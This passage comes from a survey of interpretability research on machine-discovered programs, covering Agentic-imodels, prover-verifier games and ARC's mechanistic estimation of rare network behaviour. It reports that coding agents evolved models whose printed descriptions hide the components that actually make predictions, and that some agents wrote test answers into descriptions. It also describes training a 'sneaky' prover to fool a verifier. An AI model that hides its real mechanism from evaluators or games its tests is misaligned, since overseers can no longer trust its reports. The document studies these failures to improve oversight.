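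*ResearchEVO* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has an LLM write a whole scientific paper about the winning program. In one case, the search modified a standard method for correcting errors in a quantum computer by multiplying certain numbers in it by 1.5, 1.3 or 1.2, depending on where an error occurs. This reduced the average error rate from 0.257 to 0.254. The LLM then searched the literature and proposed a physical reason for each factor.

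Zhao and colleagues call this approach "post-hoc rationalization". The reasons may well be correct, but the LLM looks for reasons that fit the result, and another LLM judges the finished paper. Neither step tests whether the proposed mechanisms caused the improvement. The generated paper also says the constants came from varying each one on validation data, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe an evolutionary search.

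Explanations based on experiments would be harder to get wrong in this way. Van Stein and colleagues propose a cycle in which an LLM-driven search produces algorithms and a benchmark measures how each component and setting affects performance on different classes of problem. Researchers would then turn the results into design rules for the next search. Existing software can do part of this: it fits a model to the results of many configurations and estimates which components matter most. The paper proposes a research programme but does not test whether people understand the resulting algorithms.

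Ablation can't always explain why a program works. For example, removing the last line of c14 would leave a rule that opens a new bin for almost every item without a perfect fit. This would prove that the line is essential, but it wouldn't explain why subtracting a neighbour's score helps.

Another approach is to look for programs that need little explaining. *EVIL* (Berghaus, 2026) used OpenEvolve to find short Python functions for three kinds of prediction problem. Each search ran for 100 iterations, took less than an hour, and cost under $1. One function fills in missing values in a series of measurements. It fills short gaps with a straight line between the known values on either side. For a long gap, it looks for an earlier stretch of the series that resembles the data just before the gap, then copies the values that followed that stretch and adjusts their level.

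When individual values were missing at random, this function had the lowest error of any method on four of eight datasets, including two the search had never used. On long gaps in motion-capture data, a neural network did better, though the results varied widely. The description suggests that the function can fail when a pattern has not occurred before, because it then has nothing useful to copy.

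Berghaus calls the functions fully interpretable and supports this with the code and short summaries, but does not test whether readers understand the functions. Even so, the gap-filling function is easier to explain than c14 because each step has a recognisable purpose. Researchers had independently proposed a similar copying method, so a reader can also draw on those researchers' findings.

### Teaching machine-found ideas to people

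People can sometimes learn from a system that has no readable program. AlphaZero, a chess system from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, and its knowledge is stored in the weights of a neural network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new chess ideas from it and teach them to four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

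The researchers represented each concept as a direction in the internal activity of AlphaZero's neural network, associated with a plan of several moves. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from examples and it matched patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games. For each remaining concept, they chose chess positions that illustrated it and used AlphaZero's move as the solution.

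The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and part of its calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
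|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 before the teaching to 24 afterwards. A correct answer meant choosing AlphaZero's move in a new position, so this was a test of simulatability. The players' comments suggest that they also understood some of the reasons for the moves. For example, one grandmaster explained that a bishop move was clever because it provoked a pawn advance that White could later exploit. That player found none of the four solutions for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

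The players did not learn every concept. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but missed its move in a later puzzle on the same concept, valuing space over material. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

The study is small, and the fourth player improved by a single puzzle. The final puzzles may have been easier than the first ones, although Schut and colleagues filtered them for quality. The players may also have learned something more general, such as considering quiet moves they would normally reject. Testing them on concepts they had not studied would help distinguish this general learning from learning the concepts themselves.

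The method also depended on the students' expertise. Schut and colleagues had no words for the new concepts and relied on elite players to work out the pattern from a few examples. These players had spent years learning to recognise patterns in chess positions, and few people have comparable experience with the internals of neural networks.

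## Searching for programs that score well on interpretability

The explanations in the previous section all came after the search had finished. A search can also reward clarity while it runs, as Virgolin and colleagues did by scoring formulas on the symbols they contain. That score only works for formulas. To score almost any kind of model, researchers can give an LLM a description of each candidate and reward the candidates whose behaviour the LLM predicts correctly.

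### Agentic-imodels

In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) built such a search for regression models, which learn to predict a number from the other columns of a table. They wanted models that AI agents could interpret while analysing data. They leave open how well their interpretability score reflects human understanding.

A coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, edits a single Python file. The file defines a model with three functions, which fit it to data, make predictions and print a description of the fitted model. The agent works in a loop like autoresearch's, but runs two evaluations after each edit. Its instructions are to invent models instead of tuning known ones, and not to write the test answers into the description. Nine runs produced 467 working models.

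The first evaluation measures accuracy on 65 public datasets, using at most 1,000 rows of each and holding back a fifth of them for testing. It ranks all the models by their error on each dataset and averages the ranks, scaled so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. The second evaluation consists of questions about the model's behaviour. For each one, a program generates artificial data from a known function, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, and fits the model to them. GPT-4o then sees only the printed description and the question. There are 200 tests of six types:

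| Type | Tests | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | Which input matters most? |
| Point simulation | 43 | What does the model predict for x₀ = 2, x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0? |
| Sensitivity | 32 | How much does the prediction change if x₀ rises by 1? |
| Counterfactual | 28 | What value of x₀ would give a prediction of 8.5? |
| Structure | 28 | Does computing a prediction take ten operations or fewer? |
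| Complex functions | 37 | What does the model predict when the data contain thresholds, curves or products? |

Singh and colleagues used 43 of these tests in the search and held out the other 157 for evaluation. They compared the evolved models with 16 existing ones, from linear regression and small decision trees to neural networks.

The existing models were either accurate or easy for GPT-4o to predict. TabPFN, a neural network for tables, had an accuracy rank of 0.16 (lower is better) but passed only 17% of the held-out tests. Linear regression passed 69% and a small decision tree 66%, but their accuracy ranks were between 0.60 and 0.82. The evolved models seemed to avoid this tradeoff. One of them, HingeEBM, had a rank of 0.19 and passed 71%. The advantage largely held up on 16 new datasets, where Singh and colleagues retested the 103 models from one run.

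### When the description leaves out part of the model

Some of the evolved models achieve this by printing one model and predicting with another. The simplest example is RidgeRFResid. It first fits a ridge regression, which is a weighted sum of the inputs with a penalty on large weights. It then trains a random forest, an average of many decision trees, on the errors that the ridge regression leaves. Its prediction is

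$$\hat y=\text{ridge}(x)+0.6\times\text{forest}(x),$$

but its description contains only the ridge regression.

Suppose the description reads y = 2x₀ + 0.5x₁ + 1. For a row with x₀ = 3 and x₁ = 2, a reader would calculate 6 + 1 + 1 = 8. Suppose also that the true values jump when x₀ passes 2.5, which a weighted sum can't represent, and that the forest has learned to add 2.5 in this region. The model then predicts 8 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 9.5. If the true value is 10.5, the forest has reduced the error from 2.5 to 1, so the model's accuracy rank improves. But the reader's answer now differs from the model's prediction by 1.5, and nothing in the description indicates this.

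The interpretability score may not penalise the difference, because the tests don't use the model fitted to this dataset. They fit a new copy to artificial data, and when those data follow a straight line, the forest has only noise to learn. If the printed equation gives 5.97 and the forest contributes −0.03, the model predicts 5.94, and a grader that allows for rounding will accept the reader's answer of 5.97. For some questions, the correct answer also comes from the function that generated the data, not the fitted model. The forest can matter on the tests with curved data, but each of those is only one test among many. RidgeRFResid passed 67% of the tests.

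Two descriptions that Singh and colleagues print for the same artificial dataset show how little the score can reveal. In these data, the effect of x₂ has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below it. HingeEBM prints

$$y = 1.9688x_0+0.5194x_1+1.5351x_2-0.1190,$$

which uses the upper slope everywhere. When x₀ and x₁ are 0 and x₂ is −1, the true value is −0.30, but the equation gives −1.65. Another evolved model, SmartAdditive, prints an equation for x₀ and x₁ and a table of corrections for x₂. For the same row, its description gives −0.26. Yet SmartAdditive passed 73% of the held-out tests and HingeEBM passed 71%, a difference of about three tests.

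Both descriptions also begin with the heading "Ridge Regression", although neither model is one.

Singh and colleagues highlight ten of the best evolved models. The table covers seven of them:

| Model | What it prints | What else it predicts with | Accuracy rank | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | Linear equation | Learned curves that correct the remaining errors | 0.19 | 71% |
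| DualPathSparseSymbolic | Short equation | Blend of tree-based models and a ridge regression | 0.29 | 71% |
| HybridGAM | Equation and tables | Random forest that corrects the remaining errors | 0.29 | 68% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | Short equation | Many small decision trees added together | 0.36 | 80% |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit | Selected terms with rounded weights | None described | 0.48 | 76% |
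| TinyDTDepth2 | Tree with four leaves | None described | 0.59 | 71% |
| SmartAdditive | Equation and tables | None described | 0.62 | 73% |

At least four of the five most accurate models on the full list use something in their predictions that they don't print. The other five have ranks between 0.48 and 0.62. SparseSignedBasisPursuit still beats linear regression on both measures, so the search found real improvements, but they are much smaller than HingeEBM's scores suggest.

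The summaries of two of Codex's models mention a "batch" predictor alongside the short equation, which suggests that the code may treat a single row differently from a whole table. If so, it would never use the more accurate predictor for questions about a single row.

Singh and colleagues openly describe the separation of display from prediction as a design pattern. They report that it appears in some form in eight of the ten models and that the agents discovered it independently in several runs. They reserve the term "reward hacking" for models whose descriptions contained answers to the development tests. These models, mostly from Codex at its highest effort setting, did much worse on the held-out tests. Among the other 228 models in that comparison, scores on the development and held-out tests had a correlation of 0.65.

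New questions expose a model that has memorised the old ones, but they won't expose a hidden forest if they use the same kind of artificial data. Hiding the questions from the agent, as Singh and colleagues suggest, has the same limitation. A more direct remedy would be to compute the printed equation on the real datasets and use its error for the accuracy rank, so that the hidden forest couldn't improve that rank.

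A stricter grader also helps. When GPT-5.4 regraded the models from one run, HingeEBM passed only 50% of the tests, and an existing model made of boosted trees fell from 53% to 15%. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the description lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. In a separate run with GPT-5.4 as the grader throughout the search, the agent favoured plainer models, and the best score was 73%, compared with 69% for linear regression.

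The evolved models helped other agents analyse data. Singh and colleagues gave ten of them to four agents working on 13 research questions, and GPT-4o compared the agents' analyses with those of human experts. Average scores rose by between 8% and 73%, while prompts that recommended existing packages made little difference. On a question about mortgage lending, the weights that HingeEBM prints led agents to report a small effect of gender. This matched the experts' analysis better, but those weights leave out any effect of gender that the model's hidden component has learned.

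### Evolving the features instead

A search cannot produce a hidden predictor if it can change only the inputs to a simple, fixed type of model. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability for each class. The inputs are ten yes-or-no features written in plain English, such as whether a text contains sports terminology. An LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the features and then judges whether each one applies to each text.

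The search measures how much accuracy falls when it removes each feature. It shows the LLM these results, along with the classifier's mistakes and how often each feature applies to each class. The LLM keeps the most useful features and replaces others, and the loop accepts the new set only if it scores better. Butler and colleagues ran 15 rounds on each of three datasets. The table shows accuracy on test data:

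| Task | Word frequencies | First set of features | Evolved features | LLM classifies directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four news topics | 80.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Seven emotions | 31.3% | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk, two classes | 62.3% | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

Evolution helped on the two harder tasks, and most of the improvement came from the first few accepted changes. The differences are uncertain because each test set had only about 100 cases, and results varied between splits of the data.

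When the LLM decided directly on the credit task, it classified 77% to 85% of applicants as risky. Counting the predictions in each class would have revealed this bias without any readable features, and an accuracy of 50.7% on two classes is already a warning. Butler and colleagues nonetheless present the bias as a failure that readable features help to expose.

The readable part of this classifier makes the final decision, and anyone can check its weights, but an LLM decides whether each feature applies. A person can look up the answer for a feature such as "at least one trade insolvent for over 60 days". Another evolved feature, whether a comment contains "aggressive action framing", is a matter of judgement, and a reader can't see how the LLM made that judgement. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the LLM's errors in assessing features pass straight into the classifier.

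### Can an LLM stand in for a human reader?

Even an accurate description might be more useful to an LLM than to a person. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs as readers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They repeated and extended the ConSim experiments, in which an LLM predicts a text classifier's labels with or without an explanation. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so an LLM that always gave the true label would score only 50%.

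On several datasets, an LLM given only the task and the class names, and none of the classifier's predictions, scored above 70%. It must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations improved its score only a little. For a classifier of professions, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. The LLM's average score was the same with both methods.

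To address this, ConSim replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so that the LLM had to learn their meaning from the explanations. Poché and colleagues then tried an explanation that gave only the name of each class. It beat every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such an explanation in every comparison and testing more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong.

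Agentic-imodels mostly prevents the first shortcut, because GPT-4o has no prior knowledge of a model fitted to artificial data. The second shortcut is similar to reciting test answers, as some models did. Following the advice to test more errors would also help with this shortcut, because a hidden forest matters most on the rows that the printed equation gets wrong.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared LLM readers with people. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. With the explanations, the accuracy of 28 people rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

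The two LLMs that did the same task gained much more, about 15 and 31 percentage points on average across three explained models. Part of this gain may have come from the LLMs guessing more often after the explanation. Before it, the weaker LLM was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of question, which suggests that it often declined to answer. On the questions that people also answered, the LLM's predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. In this experiment, an LLM was a poor guide both to what people would predict and to how much an explanation would help them.

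Researchers still use such substitutes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a copy of the explained model to predict that model's outputs, citing a positive correlation between simulatability and people's ratings of explanations. But given Hase and Bansal's results, those ratings are weak support for using the substitute.

Even simple arithmetic may affect human and LLM readers differently. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what various models would predict, and accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. The LLM's pass rates in Agentic-imodels don't consistently follow this pattern. On the development tests, its pass rate was 90% for a basic prediction and 24% with 12 active inputs. On the held-out tests, it was 29% with two to four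 inputs and 90% with seven to nine. Each held-out figure covers only three tests, so the wording or the permitted error may explain the reversal.

### What people do with a model they can predict

Being able to predict a model's output doesn't always help people notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied this in four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight inputs, and participants either saw its weights or did not. For typical apartments, all versions predicted the same price after rounding, so only the presentation differed.

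People who saw the weights of the two-input model predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw none. This is a problem for any metric that rewards a description simply for being complete.

The experiments also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which people estimated the price before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, but largely disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual layout.

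The researchers had found the flaw by using the weights to see how much the model added to the price for a bathroom, and they designed an apartment to exploit it. So seeing the weights helped people who were looking for failures, even though it hindered people who were using the model to set a price. Someone checking a safety tool is more like the researchers, though the experiments didn't test whether ordinary participants could find such flaws when asked.

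### Training for answers that people can check

OpenAI tried to improve verifiability instead of simulatability. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained an LLM to solve primary-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, its accuracy rose but its written solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

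Their alternative pairs the solver, called the prover, with a much weaker LLM, the verifier. Training repeats two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

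The sneaky solutions then become training data for the verifier, so the same trick is less likely to work in the next round. After several rounds, the helpful solutions were as easy for people to judge as the prover's solutions from before this training, and more of them were correct. The method improved accuracy about half as much as rewarding correctness alone did. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax".

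The main human test collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds for each solution. The analysis excluded four of them because their answers were no better than chance. The test covered only easy mathematics, and the training requires problems with known answers.

The method worked when the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the computation used for the prover. Training became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and the solutions were hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover.

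When the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, the accuracy of ten pilot participants did not improve significantly over three rounds. Kirchner and colleagues think the pilot may be flawed, partly because participants saw the rounds in order and may have become tired or more skilled. Agentic-imodels has no equivalent of the sneaky role, but one could add it by rewarding a second agent for finding rows where a model's description and its predictions disagree.

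*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by training one LLM only to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker system can check. Legibility improved without a loss of accuracy, but the improvement was judged qualitatively, and the paper leaves human studies to future work.

Like RidgeRFResid, this approach separates what people read from what produced the answer. That is less of a problem in mathematics, because a valid proof establishes the answer however the solver found it. A printed regression equation doesn't establish that a prediction is right, so its value to a reader depends on whether the model actually uses the equation to make predictions.

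## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

Some of the regression models in the previous section printed descriptions that left out part of what they used to make predictions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants estimators that need no such description because they would calculate a network's average behaviour, including how often it does something harmful, directly from its weights.

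Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains why an average is enough. Suppose a second program, a catastrophe detector, reads each output of an AI system and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector's average over all inputs is the probability of a catastrophe. Sampling estimates this badly when catastrophes are rare. For example, the detector might return 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and it would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see one. Someone who knew from the system's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each one separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the results. ARC would then train the system to lower the estimate. (Building a detector that a clever system can't fool is a separate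 problem.)

Nobody can do this for a large AI system yet, so ARC began with small networks whose weights are random.

### The task

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network. Each layer has n neurons, and n is the network's width. Each neuron multiplies the values of all n neurons in the layer before by its weights and adds up the results. In the hidden layers, the neuron then applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. With L hidden layers, the network computes

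$$M(x)=W^{(L+1)}\,\text{ReLU}\big(W^{(L)}\cdots\text{ReLU}(W^{(1)}x)\cdots\big).$$

Each weight is drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer. The inputs are n independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator receives one particular network's weights and has to return the average of M(x) over all inputs. An estimator that used only the distribution of the weights would have to return zero for every output, because positive and negative weights are equally likely in the last layer.

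Wu and colleagues score an estimator by its mean squared error over many random networks, at a given number of arithmetic operations. The baseline is sampling, whose mean squared error with N samples is the variance of a single output divided by N. Making the typical error ten times smaller therefore requires 100 times as many samples.

### One neuron

Take a neuron whose sum, before ReLU, is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. Write the sum as m + sz, where z is a standard normal variable. ReLU keeps the sum only when z is above −m/s, so the average output is

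$$\int_{-m/s}^{\infty}(m+sz)\,\varphi(z)\,dz = m\,\Phi(m/s)+s\,\varphi(m/s).$$

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. Wu and colleagues credit Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton with publishing formulas for the mean and variance in 1999.

If m is 0 and s is 1, the average is φ(0), or 0.399. The output has a variance of ½ − 1/(2π), or 0.341, and a standard deviation of 0.584. With 100 samples, the typical error is 0.058, about 15% of the answer. Reducing it to 0.0005 would take more than a million samples, while the formula is exact.

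The same formula gives the exact average output of a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron adds up Gaussian inputs, so its sum is exactly Gaussian, and the network's average output is a weighted sum of the neurons' averages. The argument does not require the weights to be random. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) derives the exact mean and variance for networks of this kind.

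### What changes at the second layer

A neuron in the second hidden layer adds up ReLU outputs, which are neither Gaussian nor independent. A small example shows why both facts matter. Let x be a standard normal input, and let two neurons compute a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). Each output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341.

Suppose the next neuron computes ReLU(a − b). Since a − b equals x, the true average is 0.399. An estimator that treated a and b as independent would add their variances to get 0.682, and the formula would give 0.329. This estimate omits the covariance, which is the average product of the two neurons' deviations from their means. Because a and b are never both positive, their covariance is 0 − 0.399², or −0.159. Including it raises the variance of a − b to 1, and the formula then gives the true average of 0.399.

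Now suppose the neuron computes ReLU(a + b) instead. The sum is |x|, which is never negative, so ReLU changes nothing and the true average is 0.798. Given the correct mean and variance, 0.798 and 0.363, the formula gives 0.824. This is too high because the formula assumes a Gaussian, which with that mean and variance would be negative 9% of the time, and ReLU would raise those values to zero. To correct this error, the estimator needs some information about the distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance.

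Cumulants describe that shape. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second cumulant of two variables is their covariance. In general, the average of a product is a sum over all the ways π of dividing the variables into groups:

$$E[X_1\cdots X_k]=\sum_{\pi}\ \prod_{S\in\pi}\kappa(X_i : i\in S).$$

The kth cumulant κ(X₁, …, X_k) is the average of the product X₁⋯X_k minus the terms that come from smaller groups of the variables. The third cumulant of a single variable is the average of its cubed deviation from the mean, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a Gaussian, the third cumulant and all higher ones are zero.

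If the neuron's sum has third cumulant κ₃, the corrected average is

$$m\,\Phi(m/s)+s\,\varphi(m/s)-\frac{\kappa_3}{6}\cdot\frac{m\,\varphi(m/s)}{s^3}.$$

For |x|, κ₃ is 0.218 and the estimate falls from 0.824 to 0.802, which removes most of the error. The next term uses the fourth cumulant and moves the estimate to 0.805, slightly further from the true value. Wu and colleagues also found that tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimates worse in narrow networks.

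### Cumulant propagation

In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, which makes its sum almost Gaussian. Before ReLU, the covariance between two neurons in the same layer is typically around 1/√n, and the higher cumulants are usually smaller. This is the basis of cumulant propagation, which ARC first proposed in 2022. The user picks a maximum cumulant order K. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, and returns the means of the outputs.

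For K = 2 and ReLU, the version by Wu and colleagues comes to about a dozen lines:

```
mean = zeros(n)
cov = identity(n)
for W in hidden_weights:
    mean = W @ mean                      # weighted sums
    cov = W @ cov @ W.T
    s = sqrt(diagonal(cov))
    p = Phi(mean / s)                    # chance that each neuron is active
    h = phi(mean / s)
    new_mean = mean * p + s * h          # the one-neuron formula
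    new_var = (mean**2 + s**2) * p + mean * s * h - new_mean**2
    cov = cov * outer(p, p)              # approximate covariances
    set_diagonal(cov, new_var)           # Gaussian variances
    mean = new_mean
return W_out @ mean
```

The weighted sums introduce no new error. The approximation happens at the ReLU step, where the code treats the sums as Gaussian and multiplies each covariance by both neurons' probabilities of being active. This drops the terms that contain the square and higher powers of the covariance. In the two-neuron example, it would give a covariance of −0.25 instead of −0.159. But at width 256 a typical covariance is around 1/16, so the dropped terms are small.

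A neuron's covariance with itself, its variance, does not shrink as the network gets wider, so the code calculates the variances separately. The full algorithm does something similar for higher-order cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. When K is odd, it also tracks one extra number that summarises the next order. Wu and colleagues found both adjustments by analysing the error on paper. When they removed the adjustments, the error stopped falling with width, as they had predicted.

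The table shows how error and cost grow. The costs are the largest terms in the number of operations for a ReLU network.

| K | Highest cumulants tracked | Mean squared error in wide networks | Cost of basic version | Cost of factorised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means, plus one average variance | Proportional to 1/n | 4n²L | Same |
| 2 | Covariances | Proportional to 1/n² | 7n³L | Same |
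| 3 | Third cumulants | Proportional to 1/n³ | (7/3)n⁴L | 30n³L² |
| 4 | Fourth cumulants | Proportional to 1/n⁴ | (5/4)n⁵L | 24n⁴L² |

At width 256, a full table of third cumulants has about 17 million entries and one of fourth cumulants about 4.3 billion. The factorised version stores the highest-order table in compressed form, which cuts the running time by a factor of about n, the width, but makes it grow with the square of the depth.

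Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error ε, the factorised version needs time proportional to n/ε², while sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions but not ReLU, for which the evidence is experimental.

### Where it beats sampling and where it fails

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with up to 12 hidden layers and widths up to 256. To get nearly exact answers for comparison, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256 and with the same number of operations, the factorised versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

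They conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, and their measurements roughly agree. The error of sampling, relative to the variance of the output, doesn't depend on depth. If K = 3, doubling the depth raises the method's squared error eightfold, and the factorised version needs up to four times as much computation. Sampling could then match that error with an eighth as many samples, each needing twice as much computation. The advantage over sampling therefore shrinks by a factor of up to 16, which is roughly how fast it disappears in the experiments.

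AIcrowd's *Problem Setup*, written for ARC's estimation contest, attributes the difficulty to correlations between neurons that build up from layer to layer. Cumulant propagation tracks some of these correlations, but its approximation errors carry over from each layer to the next.

The operation counts also make the method look more efficient than it is in practice. They exclude redundant work that a better program could avoid, and the code spends most of its running time on a small share of the operations, which it performs inefficiently. When compared by running time, the method often does worse than sampling.

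The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average a small probability. They compared the factorised version with K = 3 to sampling with 5,695 inputs, which took a similar number of operations. For events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, the factorised version's typical error was under 30% of the probability. Sampling's typical error for such events is ten times the probability, because sampling usually finds no cases and otherwise greatly overestimates it. For the rarest events, no method did much better than guessing zero.

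Most of the benefit came from the third cumulant. Estimating the mean and variance from samples and assuming a Gaussian worked less well. However, these events were rare only because they lay in the tail of a smooth distribution. A model that behaves differently when it detects a certain year has a specific mechanism for this, and the ordinary shape of the distribution may not reveal it. Hilton describes experiments on rare outputs of small language models, where methods that used the models' internals beat plain sampling but lost to the best methods that didn't use them.

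Since the estimates are differentiable, a training method can also use them directly. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16 this way, without running either on sampled inputs. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

People designed this algorithm, and its derivation serves the same purpose as the one for the inverse square root. It shows why the method works and lets us predict that it will fail in narrow or very deep networks. It also shows that the method assumes random weights, which will cause problems later.

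### The matching sampling principle

ARC believes that random networks are one case of a much broader rule. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that for every type of network there is a mechanistic estimator at least as good as sampling, provided someone gives it a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation may be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own description. In the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, the estimator must satisfy

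$$(\text{estimate}-\text{true average})^2\le\varepsilon^2\times\text{variance of the output}.$$

This first version has a loophole, because the explanation could state the answer. ARC therefore adds a second input, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed, and asks the estimator for the average given that input. The estimator has to meet the standard on average over the random choices of this input.

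The intuition is that an unexpected average always has a cause. Suppose a logic circuit outputs 1 49% of the time, when a simple calculation gives 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. The cause may be that several gates share the same inputs, which an explanation can state. Or the circuit may depend on only ten of its input bits and happen to output 1 slightly less often than expected. The explanation is then a list of those ten bits, and the estimator checks all 1,024 combinations of their values.

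"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the working rule that an estimator should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose the available explanation implies that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its estimate only for those 100 inputs, out of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰, and would return almost 0 until it received a better explanation.

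The conjecture is hard to refute in general, because one can always blame a bad estimate on an incomplete explanation. Particular cases are easier to test. Besides random MLPs, ARC has methods that compete with sampling on several problems with random inputs. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports such results for the overlap of random half-spaces and the number of solutions to random logic puzzles. These successes support the conjecture only where there is little structure to explain. They don't show that a good enough explanation exists for a trained network, or that anyone could find it in a reasonable time. Under a stronger form of the conjecture, finding the explanation takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the training time.

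### From random networks to trained ones

Training can make a few high-order cumulants large, and an algorithm that drops them will be wrong. Suppose two neurons each output +1 or −1 at random, and a third outputs their product. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are zero, but the third cumulant is 1. If a tenth neuron outputs the product of nine others, the connection first appears in the tenth cumulants. At width 256 there are about 10²⁴ of those, so the estimator would need an input specifying which one to calculate.

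ARC calls such hints "advice" and hopes to update the advice with each step of training. It compares this to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and a training step is the inductive step. One idea is to treat the trained weights as random draws from a more structured distribution. ARC also wants to watch the training because, in principle, someone could scramble a finished network so thoroughly that its weights reveal nothing beyond its behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View* says ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. Realistic inputs are also a problem because the questions people ask a chatbot don't follow a known formula. ARC plans to learn the distribution of inputs from samples while still analysing the network mechanistically.

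The gap appears even in very small trained networks. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. For a network with 10 parameters, ARC derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 using a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. For one with 32 parameters, ARC's method roughly matched sampling. For one with 432 parameters and 95.3% accuracy, ARC says that matching sampling would be a major research breakthrough.

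ARC understands parts of that network. Five of its 16 neurons compute recognisable quantities, such as the largest number so far or the largest with one recent number left out. ARC extended this pattern to build a larger network by hand, which reached 99% accuracy. But most of the original network's other neurons are more densely connected, and the small approximations in the analysis add up, so ARC still could not calculate how often that network is right.

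### A research problem with a score

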